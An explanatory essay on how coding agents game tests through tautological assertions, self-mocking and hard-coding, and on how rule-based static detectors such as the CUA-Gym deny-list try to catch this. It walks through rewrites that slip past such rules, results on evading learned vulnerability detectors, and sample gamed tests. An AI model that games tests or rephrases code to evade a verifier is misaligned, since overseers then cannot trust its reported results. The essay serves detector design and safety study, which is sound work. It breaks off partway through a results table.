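# How Capable Agents Evade Rule-Based Static Detectors of Specification Gaming

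## What are rule-based static detectors meant to catch?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated but misses its purpose. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or a score. Many kinds of AI systems do it, and it has become a practical problem in coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository of code, edits files, runs commands and submits a change, often with little supervision. People usually judge the change by running tests. Tests only approximate what the person who set the task wanted, so an agent can sometimes make them pass without doing the task. An agent that writes its own tests can also write ones that never fail.

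A common defence is a static detector, a program that inspects code without running it and flags suspected gaming. Each of its rules checks for one fixed condition, such as a test that contains no assertion or a script that awards points without checking anything. The detector is usually one part of a larger verifier, the whole procedure that decides whether a submission earns credit, alongside tests, human review or a second language model acting as judge. Programmers have run similar tools, called linters, on each other's code for decades, mostly to catch careless mistakes. It is an open question whether fixed rules also keep working against a capable agent under pressure to score.

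### A small bug and three tests

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, and nothing on orders of 50 or more. Its code, in a file called `shop.py`, has a slip:

```python
def delivery_cost(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

An order of exactly 50 should travel free, and this function charges for it. An agent must fix the function and supply a test that passes. The fix is one character (`>=` for `>`), and an honest test to go with it might look like this:

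```python
def test_free_delivery():
    assert shop.delivery_cost(50) == 0
    assert shop.delivery_cost(49) == 5
```

An assertion is a statement that must hold, or the test fails. This test fails on the old function and passes on the corrected one, so a pass shows that the function gives the right answer for two inputs, one on each side of the boundary where the bug was. It doesn't check any other input. The second assertion is needed because without it, a function that returned 0 for every order would pass.

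Agents do write tests that pass even when the tested code is broken. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses mutation testing, which plants faults in the code and checks whether the tests fail. In one task, the planted fault replaced a function's whole body with `return 0`. All three assertions in GPT-5.4's test still held because the model had chosen a scenario in which the function had nothing to do. Nothing in the text of such a test looks dishonest, and the agent may well have written it in good faith.

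The next test is another matter:

```python
def test_free_delivery():
    cost = shop.delivery_cost(50)
    assert cost == 0 or True
```

This is a tautological assertion, one that holds whatever the tested code does, because "something, or true" is always true. The test calls the function, so a pass shows that `delivery_cost(50)` runs without crashing, but it shows nothing about whether the answer is right, and the test passes even with the bug in place.

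The last of the three replaces the function it claims to test:

```python
def test_free_delivery():
    with patch("shop.delivery_cost", return_value=0):
        assert shop.delivery_cost(50) == 0
```

In this example of self-mocking, `patch`, a standard Python tool, replaces `delivery_cost` with a stand-in that returns 0, and the test then confirms that the stand-in returns 0. The assertion is the same as the first one in the honest test and could fail in principle, but the real function never runs. The test would pass even if the function's body only raised an error. In a summary of results, all three tests appear as passes.

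Mocking is in itself ordinary good practice. A mock is a stand-in for something the code depends on, such as a database or a payment service. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a mock makes a test stricter. A function charges a bank card in at most three attempts and should retry only if the bank's server times out. The test replaces the bank with a mock that times out once and then approves. A faulty version of the function makes a third request after the approval. It still returns the correct final answer, so an assertion on the result would miss the fault, but an assertion that the mock received exactly two requests catches it. Unlike the mock in the toy test, this one replaces the bank and not the charging function.

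*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) contains instructions for a language model that labels an agent's edits. They define a hack as an edit whose purpose is to pass the tests by some route other than a correct general solution. This includes branches that recognise particular test inputs and code that reads the test file to decide what to return, but not caching for speed or ordinary attempts that happen to be wrong or incomplete. A static detector can't observe an edit's purpose, so it can only look for traces that gaming tends to leave in code.

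### How a detector reads code

The simplest method is text matching, in which the detector searches a file's characters for a pattern. In the delivery example, a rule could flag any line of a test file that contains `or True`. This rule catches the tautological test, but it would also flag a comment containing the same text, because text matching doesn't distinguish comments from code.

A more careful detector first parses the code into a syntax tree, in which each statement is a node with its parts beneath it. The assertion in the tautological test becomes an assertion node with an "or" node beneath it, and the "or" node has the comparison `cost == 0` on one side and the constant `True` on the other. The tree omits spacing and comments. The rule can now refer to the code's structure and flag any assertion whose condition is an "or" with the constant `True` on either side. Trees also help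 with constructions that look different but do the same job. To count assertions in tests that agents wrote, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) searches the syntax tree both for plain `assert` statements and for calls to a testing framework's own assertion functions. A rule against tests without assertions would flag many legitimate tests if it recognized only the plain form.

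Neither method is much use against self-mocking unless the detector also follows references, which means working out which definition each name points to and which pieces of code can reach which others. One such rule starts from the test, follows every call to its definition, and flags the test if no path leads to the function under repair. For the third toy test, the detector has to match the text inside `patch(...)` to `delivery_cost` and treat that name as pointing to a stand-in within the indented block. The same tracing finds assertions in a helper function that nothing calls.

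*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) applies such rules, which check how parts of the code connect, to the simulated tools that benchmarks offer to agents. One rule flags a parameter that a function reads only to log it or repeat it in a message, which suggests that the tool accepts an instruction and ignores it. Another flags paired functions, such as "book" and "cancel", if one never refers to a field that the other writes.

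Real rule sets mix clear-cut conditions with debatable ones. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests for a benchmark in which other agents must rebuild a program from its executable and documentation. Their linter screens those tests with 21 rules. Several describe tests that verify nothing: a test with no assertions, a body that does nothing, an assertion of the form `X or True`, a test that writes the file it then compares against. Others are rules of thumb. The linter flags any search for output text shorter than 15 characters, on the grounds that a short string will match by accident, and it flags any test that checks only whether the program exited normally. A reasonable engineer could write either of those in good faith, but the linter treats both as serious because a trivially wrong program would probably pass.

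### Why teams like rules

A scan of this kind takes little computing and no calls to a language model, so a team can run it on every submission. It also gives the same code the same verdict each time, which an LLM judge (a language model asked to decide whether a submission is gaming) may not. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access and asked nine such judges whether each run had cheated, mostly by looking up the original source code. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of tasks. The comparison is loose because that question is harder than any on the linter's list.

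Rules are also auditable. Anyone can read the condition, see which line triggered it and argue that it is wrong. Since the detector never executes the code, it can inspect an untrusted script safely and check parts of a program that a test run would not reach. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes a case where static checking is useful. Its agents write scripts for chip-design software through a Python interface that lists functions whether or not they exist underneath. An agent can call an invented function, see no error in its own trial run, and then fail the hidden test. The static checker parses the script into a syntax tree, extracts each call, checks it against the documentation for four kinds of misuse, and returns any problems to the agent to fix before submission.

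The drawback of rule-based detectors is that someone has to know what to forbid. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) planted 31 defects in code changes. Most broke a project's own conventions, and some were new components without the test the project required. No free analysis tool had the relevant rules by default. Several accept custom rules, but a person must write them for each project.

### A working rule set: the CUA-Gym scan

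Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually explicit example in *CUA-GYM*, where the suspect code is the grader. They build training tasks for computer-use agents, which operate desktop and web applications through screenshots and clicks. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a reward script that inspects the machine afterwards and returns a score between 0 and 1. Writing these by hand takes experts hours, so language models do it. One model, the Generator, prepares two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task already done. Another, the Discriminator, writes the reward script without access to the Generator's code. The script must return 0 on the first machine and 1 on the second.

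Those two conditions leave room for shortcuts. If the task is to produce a formatted report, a script that merely asks whether the report file exists will return 0 before and 1 after, and will later pay a trained agent in full for an empty file. So a static scan checks every reward script against a deny-list, a set of patterns that it may not contain:

- a variable that records a successful check, such as `chart_verified`, set directly to true with no computation
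- a variable set to a constant and then added to the score, with no evaluation in between
- a function that returns 0.5 or 1.0 on its success path without inspecting the machine
- points for the bare existence of a file, with no look at its contents
- any use of `subprocess`, the Python module that launches other programs
- a comment that asserts a check, followed by points, with no code that performs the check

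The scan combines text patterns with a walk over the syntax tree, probably because the last rule concerns comments. Python's standard syntax tree discards them, so that rule has to work on the text. The ban on `subprocess` differs from the other five rules because it also excludes some legitimate code. Wang and colleagues justify it by saying that outside programs give results that are hard to reproduce and easy to fake. That is true, but a legitimate script might well need one, and the ban rules it out in exchange for a condition that is simple to enforce.

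A match ends the round. The system prompts the Discriminator again with the matched pattern as feedback, and a structured review file records the pattern next to the scores that the script gave on the two machines. After five failed rounds, the pipeline drops the task. Surviving tasks go through a vote by several language models and then trial runs by a strong agent. These later stages removed roughly 4,400 more tasks, for faults that included defective rewards, ambiguous instructions, and problems that the strong agent could not solve. Wang and colleagues write that the scan reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, and they name overly loose checks as one kind of reward hacking that remains. For instance, a script that opens the report and confirms only that it contains some text matches nothing on the list.

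### What a count of mocks can show

The largest body of evidence on agents' testing habits also comes from a static rule, and it is easy to read too much into it. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined about 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a codebase) made during 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained configuration files for coding agents. Of the 11,035 agent commits that touched tests, 36 percent added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the 158,326 such commits by others.

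Their detector searches identifiers, the names programmers give to things in code, for words such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy". It also looks for a few standard uses of `patch`. It counts a commit if the added lines contain at least one such name that does not appear in the deleted lines. When the researchers checked 100 flagged commits by hand, 94 contained mocks. This check measures how often a flag is right, but not how many mocks the detector misses because their names, such as `TestServer`, contain none of the listed words.

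The rule also doesn't check what a mock replaces, so it would flag both the self-mocking delivery test and the careful test of card payments. Mocking usually has a legitimate reason. Ning and colleagues cite an earlier study by Spadini and others in which 83 percent of tests with mocks arose where the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Projects also differ in policy, so the same mock can follow the instructions in one repository and violate them in another. The home-automation project Home Assistant tells agents in its instruction file to mock external services, and 61 of the 87 agent commits that touched its tests added mocks. Another project, browser-use, forbids mocks except for the language model itself. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which seemed to fall outside the exception.

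The gap also shrinks in a fairer comparison within single repositories. In those with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share was 27 percent for agents and 24 percent for everyone else, a negligible effect. In those with 50 or more, it was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for everyone else, a small effect. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026) used a different static tool, which looks for ten "test smells", or patterns associated with poorly designed tests. It found no practically meaningful difference between changes people made with agents and changes they made alone. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes smell counts as reports on design, which only approximate quality, and notes that a smelly test may still catch faults reliably. The mock figures are thus decent evidence that agents use mocks somewhat more often, but almost no evidence about how often they game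 tests.

### Audit, reward and feedback

Whether a rule holds up depends a good deal on what happens to its verdict, and evidence from one use transfers poorly to another.

Hora and Robbes audited existing code, whose writers had never heard of the detector and so had no reason to evade it. In an audit, a rule can be crude because a person can sort through the flags. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, extracts the numbers and strings from an agent's change and looks for any that also occur in the tests, as a sign that the agent has hard-coded expected answers. The legitimate fix to `delivery_cost` would trigger this rule because 50 appears in both the corrected line and the test, so TestJack requires a person to judge each match. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* also treats a static flag only as a candidate for human review.

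When the rule is part of a training reward, it affects what the model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of output more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a passing test and 0 if the rule against `or True` fires. The tautological test then scores 0. The self-mocking test scores 1 every time, whereas the honest test scores 1 only when the agent has fixed the bug. If the agent fixes the bug in seven attempts out of ten, the honest test averages 0.7, so training will favour self-mocking as long as no rule covers it. This can happen even if the model doesn't know the rule exists or intend to evade it.

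An agent can also see the verdict and respond to it within a single task, without any training. The agents in *Fixed or Deleted?* received a checker's findings at the start of each run. Yang and colleagues sent flagged tests back to the agent that had written them, and the linter and trial runs together cut the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5 to 3.7 percent. It is unclear how much of that drop came from the linter alone. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check for weak assertions and also returns its findings, alongside three checks that execute the tests, one of them against a dummy program. In CUA-Gym, the Discriminator is told which pattern the scan matched and tries again, although the output goes on to train a different model. An agent that sees the findings can repair the fault, delete the offending code, or write the same thing in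 a form that the rule does not describe. The detector on its own will accept any of the three.

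## Why can a fixed pattern miss the behaviour it was written for?

A fixed pattern matches particular text, but the same behaviour can be written in endlessly many ways. An agent that knows the rule, or sees that it fired, can write the behaviour differently. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that models have already used several methods to pass coding tests that no honest solution could pass, by editing the tests, redefining comparison operators, storing extra state and special-casing inputs. Deeper analysis of the code can catch more of these variants, but a theorem from the 1950s guarantees that no detector can judge every program's behaviour correctly. The theorem matters less for ordinary test code than it may seem to, and the simplest rules fail for unrelated reasons.

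### Four versions of one assertion

The tautological test in the delivery example ended with `assert cost == 0 or True`. Here are three other ways to write an assertion that holds for any price:

```python
assert cost == 0 or (True)

ok = True
assert cost == 0 or ok

assert cost == 0 or cost != 0
```

A text search for `or True` misses the version with parentheses. A rule on the syntax tree catches it, because Python's tree leaves out redundant parentheses. The same rule misses the version with `ok`, where the right-hand side of the "or" is a name rather than the constant `True`. Catching that one takes data-flow analysis, which follows values from where the program sets them to where it uses them. Tracking constants isn't enough for the last version, because `cost` could have any value. The detector has to establish that the two comparisons are opposites, which a tool that reasons about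 logical formulas can do.

All four pass when run against the original, buggy function, whereas the honest test fails. A check based on that run doesn't depend on how the author phrased the assertion. It measures something slightly different, though, because a test can also pass on the buggy function if it uses an input that doesn't trigger the bug. For example, `assert shop.delivery_cost(60) == 0` is a good assertion that happens to miss the boundary.

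A rule-writer can't add a pattern for every version, because there are infinitely many. `True` could become `1 < 2`, `1 < 3`, and so on, and any of these could pass through a chain of variables of any length. A more general analysis can cover an infinite family at once, as constant tracking does for simple chains of variables. It is harder to determine whether any analysis could cover all the families.

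Even an analysis that tracks values is still sensitive to how the code is written. Abstract interpretation, a general method for building such analyses, runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Suppose the descriptions are ranges, and `cost` is known to lie between 0 and 5. Then `assert cost * 0 == 0` and `assert cost - cost == 0` both always pass, but the analysis can prove only the first. Multiplying the range by 0 gives exactly 0, while subtracting the range from itself gives anything from −5 to 5.

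In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) treat this dependence on phrasing as inherent in the method. They also prove that, for any non-trivial choice of descriptions, no procedure can list all the programs that the analysis handles without losing precision. In *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, Monniaux (2022) writes that users may see an incomplete method succeed or fail depending on program details that seem irrelevant.

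### Why no procedure settles the question for every test

A rule against tautological assertions tries to answer the question "can this assertion ever fail?" To see why no procedure answers it for every test, take any program P and build this one:

```python
def test_p():
    run(P)
    assert False
```

Suppose `run` has no time limit and returns whenever P stops, even if P crashes. If P stops, the test goes on to `assert False` and fails. If P runs forever, the test never reaches the assertion. The assertion therefore fails exactly when P halts.

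Suppose a detector always finished and always answered the question correctly. Running it on `test_p` would then reveal whether P halts. That would solve the halting problem, which has no general solution, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. For any supposed halting-checker, a programmer can write a program that passes its own code to the checker, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker is wrong about that program, so no checker is right about every program, and the perfect detector can't exist either.

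Nobody would submit `test_p`, but simpler analyses face the same obstacle. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) applies the argument to whether a variable keeps one value throughout a run. If a program changes the variable only after some other program has stopped, deciding whether the variable keeps one value requires deciding whether that other program stops. A data-flow rule has to decide whether `ok` keeps one value.

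Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the construction to automated gates, which they define as programs, such as static analysers, that must finish with a decision to accept or reject an update to an agent. They build an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, because a gate that errs at most a third of the time could be turned into one that never errs by working through every possible sequence of coin flips. An agent that can't read the gate's code can't build this particular update, but the update still exists, and each acceptance or rejection gives the agent some information about how the gate decides.

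### What Rice's theorem does and does not imply

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if any two programs that compute the same thing either both have it or both lack it, and non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

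If a scan always finishes, flags some programs and passes others, it must flag one program and pass another that behaves identically. Otherwise it would decide a non-trivial semantic property, which Rice's theorem rules out. If the scan is meant to detect a behaviour, one of those two verdicts is wrong, and the error may be either a miss or a false alarm.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it implies little about any particular program. For each of the toy assertions above, some analysis gives the right answer. The theorem also gives no error rate, so a detector could be right about every test written this year and wrong only about oddities such as `test_p`. Nor does it apply to questions about text, such as whether a file contains `or True`, which a scan can always answer correctly.

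The theorem also doesn't explain why simple rules fail. A pair of parentheses was enough to defeat the text search, even though recognising parentheses is a decidable problem. An agent under pressure to score doesn't need to find the hard cases that the theorem guarantees exist while easy ones remain.

### One failure proves more than any number of passes

It is easier to show that an assertion can fail than to show that it can't. If the honest delivery test fails on the buggy function, that one run proves it can fail. If the tautological test passes on the buggy function, it might still fail on some other version, and passing on a thousand more versions wouldn't rule that out. *Static Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, makes the same point about testing in general, that a failure proves a problem exists but a pass doesn't guarantee there isn't one.

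The difference also holds in theory. A procedure could try every possible version of the tested function in turn, giving each a little running time, then going back and giving each a little more. If the assertion can fail, this search will eventually find a failure, though it may take impractically long. If it can't, the search never ends. We can prove without searching that some assertions cannot fail, such as "something, or true", which is always true. But no method finds such a proof for every assertion that cannot fail.

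An assertion that can fail can still be useless as a test. `assert cost * cost >= 0` fails if the function returns "not a number", a special value in Python's arithmetic for which the comparison is false. But it passes for any ordinary number, because squares are never negative, so it can't tell a correct delivery charge from a wrong one. A better requirement for a test that accompanies a repair is that it fails on the bug being repaired.

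### Judging a detector by the rewrites it survives

For every detector there is some rewrite that defeats it, so it is more useful to ask which rewrites a given detector can handle. Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues made this question precise in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2007) by judging a detector relative to a class of behaviour-preserving changes. They studied malware, whose writers disguise known malicious code to get it past scanners, but the definitions fit any detector that looks for variants of something known.

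Let M be a malicious program, O a way of rewriting programs, and D a detector, where D(P, M) = 1 means that D reports M, or a disguised version of it, inside program P. The detector is complete for O if it has no misses, meaning that it reports every program that contains O(M), whatever M is. It is sound for O if it has no false alarms, meaning that every program it reports contains O(M).

To deal with many rewrites at once, Dalla Preda and colleagues describe each program by its traces, the sequences of states it passes through when it runs. They compare traces after discarding whatever the rewrite can change. They call a rewrite conservative if the new program keeps the original effects on memory in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. Inserting instructions that do nothing is conservative, and so is shuffling the code and adding jumps that restore the order of execution.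 Renaming variables isn't, so they handle it separately, by giving the variables standard names in the order the program first assigns them values.

In an extended version from 2008, Dalla Preda and colleagues apply the framework to signature matching, the traditional method of virus scanners, which searches a program for a run of consecutive commands from the malware. They assume an ideal signature, one that occurs in a program exactly when the program is infected. On that assumption, signature matching is sound for every rewrite, but complete only for rewrites that leave the signature intact. Inserting one harmless jump into the signature is enough to cause a miss. A looser pattern that allows other commands in between still matches after insertions, but not after a command is replaced with an equivalent one.

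They also examine a more advanced detector that looks for a template of malicious behaviour and checks how values flow through the program. If its supporting analyses work perfectly, it catches every variant made by reordering code, inserting commands that do nothing, or renaming. It still misses some variants that replace commands with equivalent ones, because it compares individual actions.

The soundness result adds little, because the definition of an ideal signature already assumes most of it. `or True` is not an ideal signature, because it also appears in comments. The completeness result is almost obvious, but it shows that a claim about a rule should specify which changes the rule covers. The text search for `or True` is complete for changes elsewhere in the file. The tree rule is also complete for changes to spacing and redundant parentheses. Constant tracking also covers constants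 that the author has named or copied, at least in code without complicated branches. None of the three is complete for a rewrite that produces `cost == 0 or cost != 0`.

The terms "miss" and "false alarm" are clearer than "sound", which writers on static analysis often use the other way round from writers on malware detection. In both usages a sound tool makes only true claims, but a malware detector claims that something bad is present, while a verifier claims that nothing bad is. Monniaux calls an analysis sound if it never claims a property that doesn't hold, which means that a sound bug-finding tool never misses a bug. Smaragdakis, in lecture slides from the University of Athens, likewise says that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder".

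The framework understates the problem in one respect when applied to coding agents. A malware author has to keep the malicious behaviour, since that is the point of the program, but an agent that games a test only needs the test to pass. It can replace the tautological assertion with self-mocking. Because self-mocking is a different behaviour, a detector that recognised every possible rewrite of the tautology would still miss it.

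### How much of the limit remains for test code

Malware researchers have often cited undecidability as a reason perfect detection is impossible. In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, presented at the RAID 2013 security conference, Bueno, Compton and colleagues objected that the usual proofs assume a machine with unlimited time and memory. They tested this objection on unpacking, in which a program arrives compressed or encrypted, restores its hidden code and runs it. They define a program as unpacking if it executes anything outside its original instructions or overwrites one of them.

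Without limits on a program's memory or running time, detecting this behaviour is undecidable. With a limit on memory it becomes decidable, because the program has only finitely many possible states and must be repeating itself once it has run for more steps than there are states. This is still impractical, since even for a program restricted to ten bits of working space, the bound on the number of steps in the proof has more than 3,000 digits. With a limit on running time, detection is trivial in principle, because one can run the program on every permitted input until the time is up.

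Bueno and colleagues also consider whether any input makes a program unpack within a given number of steps. This problem is NP-complete, so an offending input is quick to confirm, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They acknowledge that the problem is still hard, but point to progress in hardware verification, where tools went from handling designs with about 16 one-bit memory elements in the early 1980s to designs with around 5,000. Part of that progress came from looking only a limited number of steps ahead, which finds shallow faults and misses deep ones. They say they have no definite answer to how many steps are enough, and they leave out programs that hide their code behind a custom interpreter.

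Test code suits this reply well, because teams commonly run tests under a time limit anyway. With a one-minute limit, one can find out what `test_p` does by running it. But the tested code might still do a huge range of things. There are more than 10^197 possible texts of 100 characters, so nobody can try every faulty version of even a short function. The structure of a test often helps, because an assertion that uses the result of a single call depends only on the returned value. A tool can then reason about possible values instead of possible functions.

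A time limit also changes what a gate measures, from whether a program can solve a task to whether it can solve it in time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that pass a perfectly reliable gate with a time limit and still make the program worse. For example, a program might solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count, and so score 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was still too slow. After five updates the score has risen to 5, but the program can now solve only five of the ten tasks, even with enough time. None of the updates is adversarial. Occasionally re-running the evaluation with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

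Another reply is that a detector can reject whatever it cannot analyse. The Wellesley College lecture *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) presents this conservative approximation as one of the two standard ways of dealing with Rice's theorem, alongside restricted systems. The impossibility proof allows it, because the proof rules out only a gate that never accepts a bad update and never rejects a good one. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, but it is useless. A better design accepts an update only if it comes with a proof of improvement that the gate can check. Such a gate also never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many good ones.

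Tests are easier to certify than updates. A single finite run is enough to show that an assertion can fail, so every assertion that can fail has a certificate of this kind. An author fixing a bug can produce one by running the test on the buggy code. A verifier can then accept only tests that fail on the old function and pass on the new one. Legitimate tests for code that already works take more effort under this policy, because someone first has to plant a fault. The policy is harder to apply with a detector that never runs code. It would have to reject any assertion whose values come from a database or an outside library it can't inspect, and many legitimate tests contain such assertions.

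The remaining option is to restrict the language. For example, an allow-list rule could accept only assertions that call the function under test with constants and compare the result with a constant. This rule excludes all four tautological versions, and every assertion it accepts could fail, because the function could return something else. A parser can enforce the rule in one pass. Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove that, although nobody can list all the programs that a given analysis handles without loss, a decidable collection of programs can include at least one version of everything that those programs compute. In principle, then, a restriction can exclude many program texts without excluding any of the behaviours, but their proof doesn't provide a practical language for writing tests.

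The restriction makes real tests harder to write because it forbids loops over many inputs, approximate comparisons, checks that an error occurs, and useful mocks, such as one that stands in for a bank. It can also be evaded unless it covers code outside the assertions, because Python lets other code change what a name refers to, as self-mocking does. The restriction guarantees only that an assertion can fail, so `assert shop.delivery_cost(60) == 0` would satisfy it and still miss the bug.

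The function under repair has to stay in full Python, where a rule can mistake a legitimate fix for gaming, or the reverse. An agent could fix `delivery_cost` by leaving the faulty condition alone and adding `if total == 50: return 0` before the final `return 5`. A rule against hard-coding test inputs would flag this branch, because it checks for the exact input that the test uses. But the repair is correct, because the two conditions together give free delivery on every order of 50 or more.

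## How have pattern-based code scanners fared against authors who adapt?

Among pattern-based scanners, virus scanners have the longest record against people trying to evade them. In the early 2000s, most commercial scanners relied on signatures taken from known malware. This worked well on copies, and virus writers reuse a lot of code. The Sobig worm, for instance, had gone through six versions by the summer of 2003, each only slightly different from the last. Signatures worked less well on viruses that changed their own code as they spread. Polymorphic viruses encrypt the harmful part and vary the routine that decrypts it, and metamorphic viruses rewrite their code each time they replicate.

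In *Testing Malware Detectors* (2004), Christodorescu and Jha pointed out that the tests of the day did not measure this weakness. Certification laboratories required a scanner to catch every virus on a list of those in circulation and at least 90 percent of a larger collection of others. A scanner could meet both requirements and still miss a slightly altered copy of a listed virus. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (2003), they had already reported that very simple behaviour-preserving changes defeated three commercial scanners.

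The 2004 study tested scanners from Symantec, McAfee and Sophos on variants of eight Visual Basic viruses, all of which the scanners caught in their original form. A program generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus, using four kinds of change: renaming variables, inserting code that does nothing, reordering the file without changing the order of execution, and encoding part of the program so that it is decoded only when it runs. Reordering and encoding caused far more misses than the other two. The scanners also had different weaknesses. McAfee's caught almost all the renamed variants, while Symantec's did well on reordered ones.

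Reordering should have been easier for a static detector to handle than encoding, because the detector can undo reordering by following the order in which the instructions execute, while the encoded part of a program stays unreadable until something decodes it.

Christodorescu and Jha also recovered many of the signatures, using only each scanner's verdicts on altered programs. For four of the viruses, they compared the signature's length with the share of variants the scanner missed, across twelve pairs of scanner and virus. In five pairs, the signature covered the entire virus, and the scanner missed 75 to 100 percent of the variants. In the other seven, the signature covered 3 to 41 percent of the virus, and the scanner missed 5 to 85 percent. A short signature therefore helped, but not reliably, because a change can easily fall inside a short signature too.

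Long signatures have the advantage that harmless programs rarely contain them. The experiment included no harmless programs, so it did not measure false alarms. The researchers did encounter one, however, when they saved a draft of their paper with the extracted signatures in a table and the antivirus program on one author's computer quarantined it.

### Matching what instructions do

In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues argued that the problem arises because pattern matching ignores what instructions mean. Their detector looks for templates, which describe a harmful behaviour without fixing the exact instructions. One template, for programs that unpack themselves, requires a loop that reads data from one area of memory and writes to another, followed by a jump into the area just written. To report a match, the detector has to establish that the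 program jumps to the place it wrote to. Whether it does depends on the values the program computes, which don't change when someone renames a variable or inserts a few irrelevant instructions. Dalla Preda and colleagues later analysed the detector's limits.

In experiments, a template-based detector recognised variants of known malware, withstood common disguises and added relatively little running time. A template can also match a previously unseen program, which a signature can do only by luck. But someone still has to base each template on a behaviour that harmless programs seldom show.

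In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed that malware authors who anticipate semantic detectors can evade them too, and that some disguises are provably hard for any static analysis to resolve. The researchers considered flagging every program that looks deliberately obscured, but expected false alarms because companies obscure legitimate software to protect their intellectual property.

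Their preferred answer was dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs. Most disguises change only how the code looks before it runs, so they stop working once it executes. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda called dynamic analysis "a necessary complement" to static detection. It can't replace static detection because a run reveals only the behaviour that its particular inputs trigger. A program that does harm on one date in the year will usually look harmless when run, but static analysis can examine the branch that the run never reached.

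### Small edits that flip a learned verdict

Instead of writing patterns by hand, a team can train a classifier on labelled code or use a language model to judge it. Adversarial examples can fool both kinds of analyser. These are slightly altered inputs that change the verdict without changing the correct answer. For code, the alteration is a small edit that preserves behaviour. Most of the research concerns vulnerability detectors, which look for security flaws rather than gaming but face the same difficulty of judging behaviour from text.

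Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six trained classifiers on two datasets with 11 behaviour-preserving changes, such as adding a comment or reordering a function's parameters, none of them designed to fool a particular model. On the dataset where they measured accuracy, the average fell by 2.5 points from 65.7 percent. Extra white space made almost no difference, while adding an empty function and a call to it lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 18.1 points, depending on the model.

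They then tried adversarial training, which adds altered code to the training data. When the test used the same change as the training, the models recovered 69 percent of the lost score on one dataset and 66 percent on the other. When the test used a different change, they lost 30 and 78 percent more than they had without the extra training. Training on a random mixture of changes did somewhat better and recovered part of the loss even on a change left out of the mixture, but the models had still mostly learned to ignore the particular changes they had seen.

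A harder test used pairs made of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. In the delivery example, the two functions would differ only in `>` and `>=`. The six classifiers averaged 43 percent accuracy on these pairs, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A manual check of 100 functions labeled vulnerable found no flaw in 23 and was inconclusive for another 9. These labeling problems make the absolute scores less trustworthy, but they are unlikely to explain why the models did so much worse on pairs than on the standard test.

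A model can look robust in one study and fragile in another. UniXcoder, one of the six classifiers, lost 4.3 points of accuracy in the experiment just described, the largest average drop in its group. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), which rewrote conditions and loops in four equivalent ways, it lost 0.1 percent on average. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI-for-code security with its own experiments, found a mean relative change in accuracy of about 6 percent under another set of edits. The training and data also differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that calling a model robust, like calling a fixed rule robust, means little without specifying the class of edits.

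*SoK* also tested six large language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Their mean relative changes ranged from about 4 to 19 percent and had little relation to accuracy on unaltered code. GPT-4o was the most stable, partly because its accuracy on one group of samples was low to begin with. Renaming and false signs of safety checks misled all the models, which *SoK* attributes to reliance on superficial features of the text.

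Editing code doesn't always help its author evade a detector. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a detector that gives a language model information about the program's structure. On one dataset, behaviour-preserving changes to the code made the detector catch more vulnerabilities but also raise more false alarms.

### Optimised edits and false reassurances

The studies so far mostly applied fixed kinds of edit. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) tested edits optimised against a detector. The study used 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, six language models as detectors and five attack variants. A vulnerability counted as resistant only if the model still reported it under all five. The table gives results for edits optimised on a separate model and applied unchanged to these six, as percentages of all 5,000 functions.

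| Model | Detected before the edits | Still detected under all five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 3.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 6.0 |
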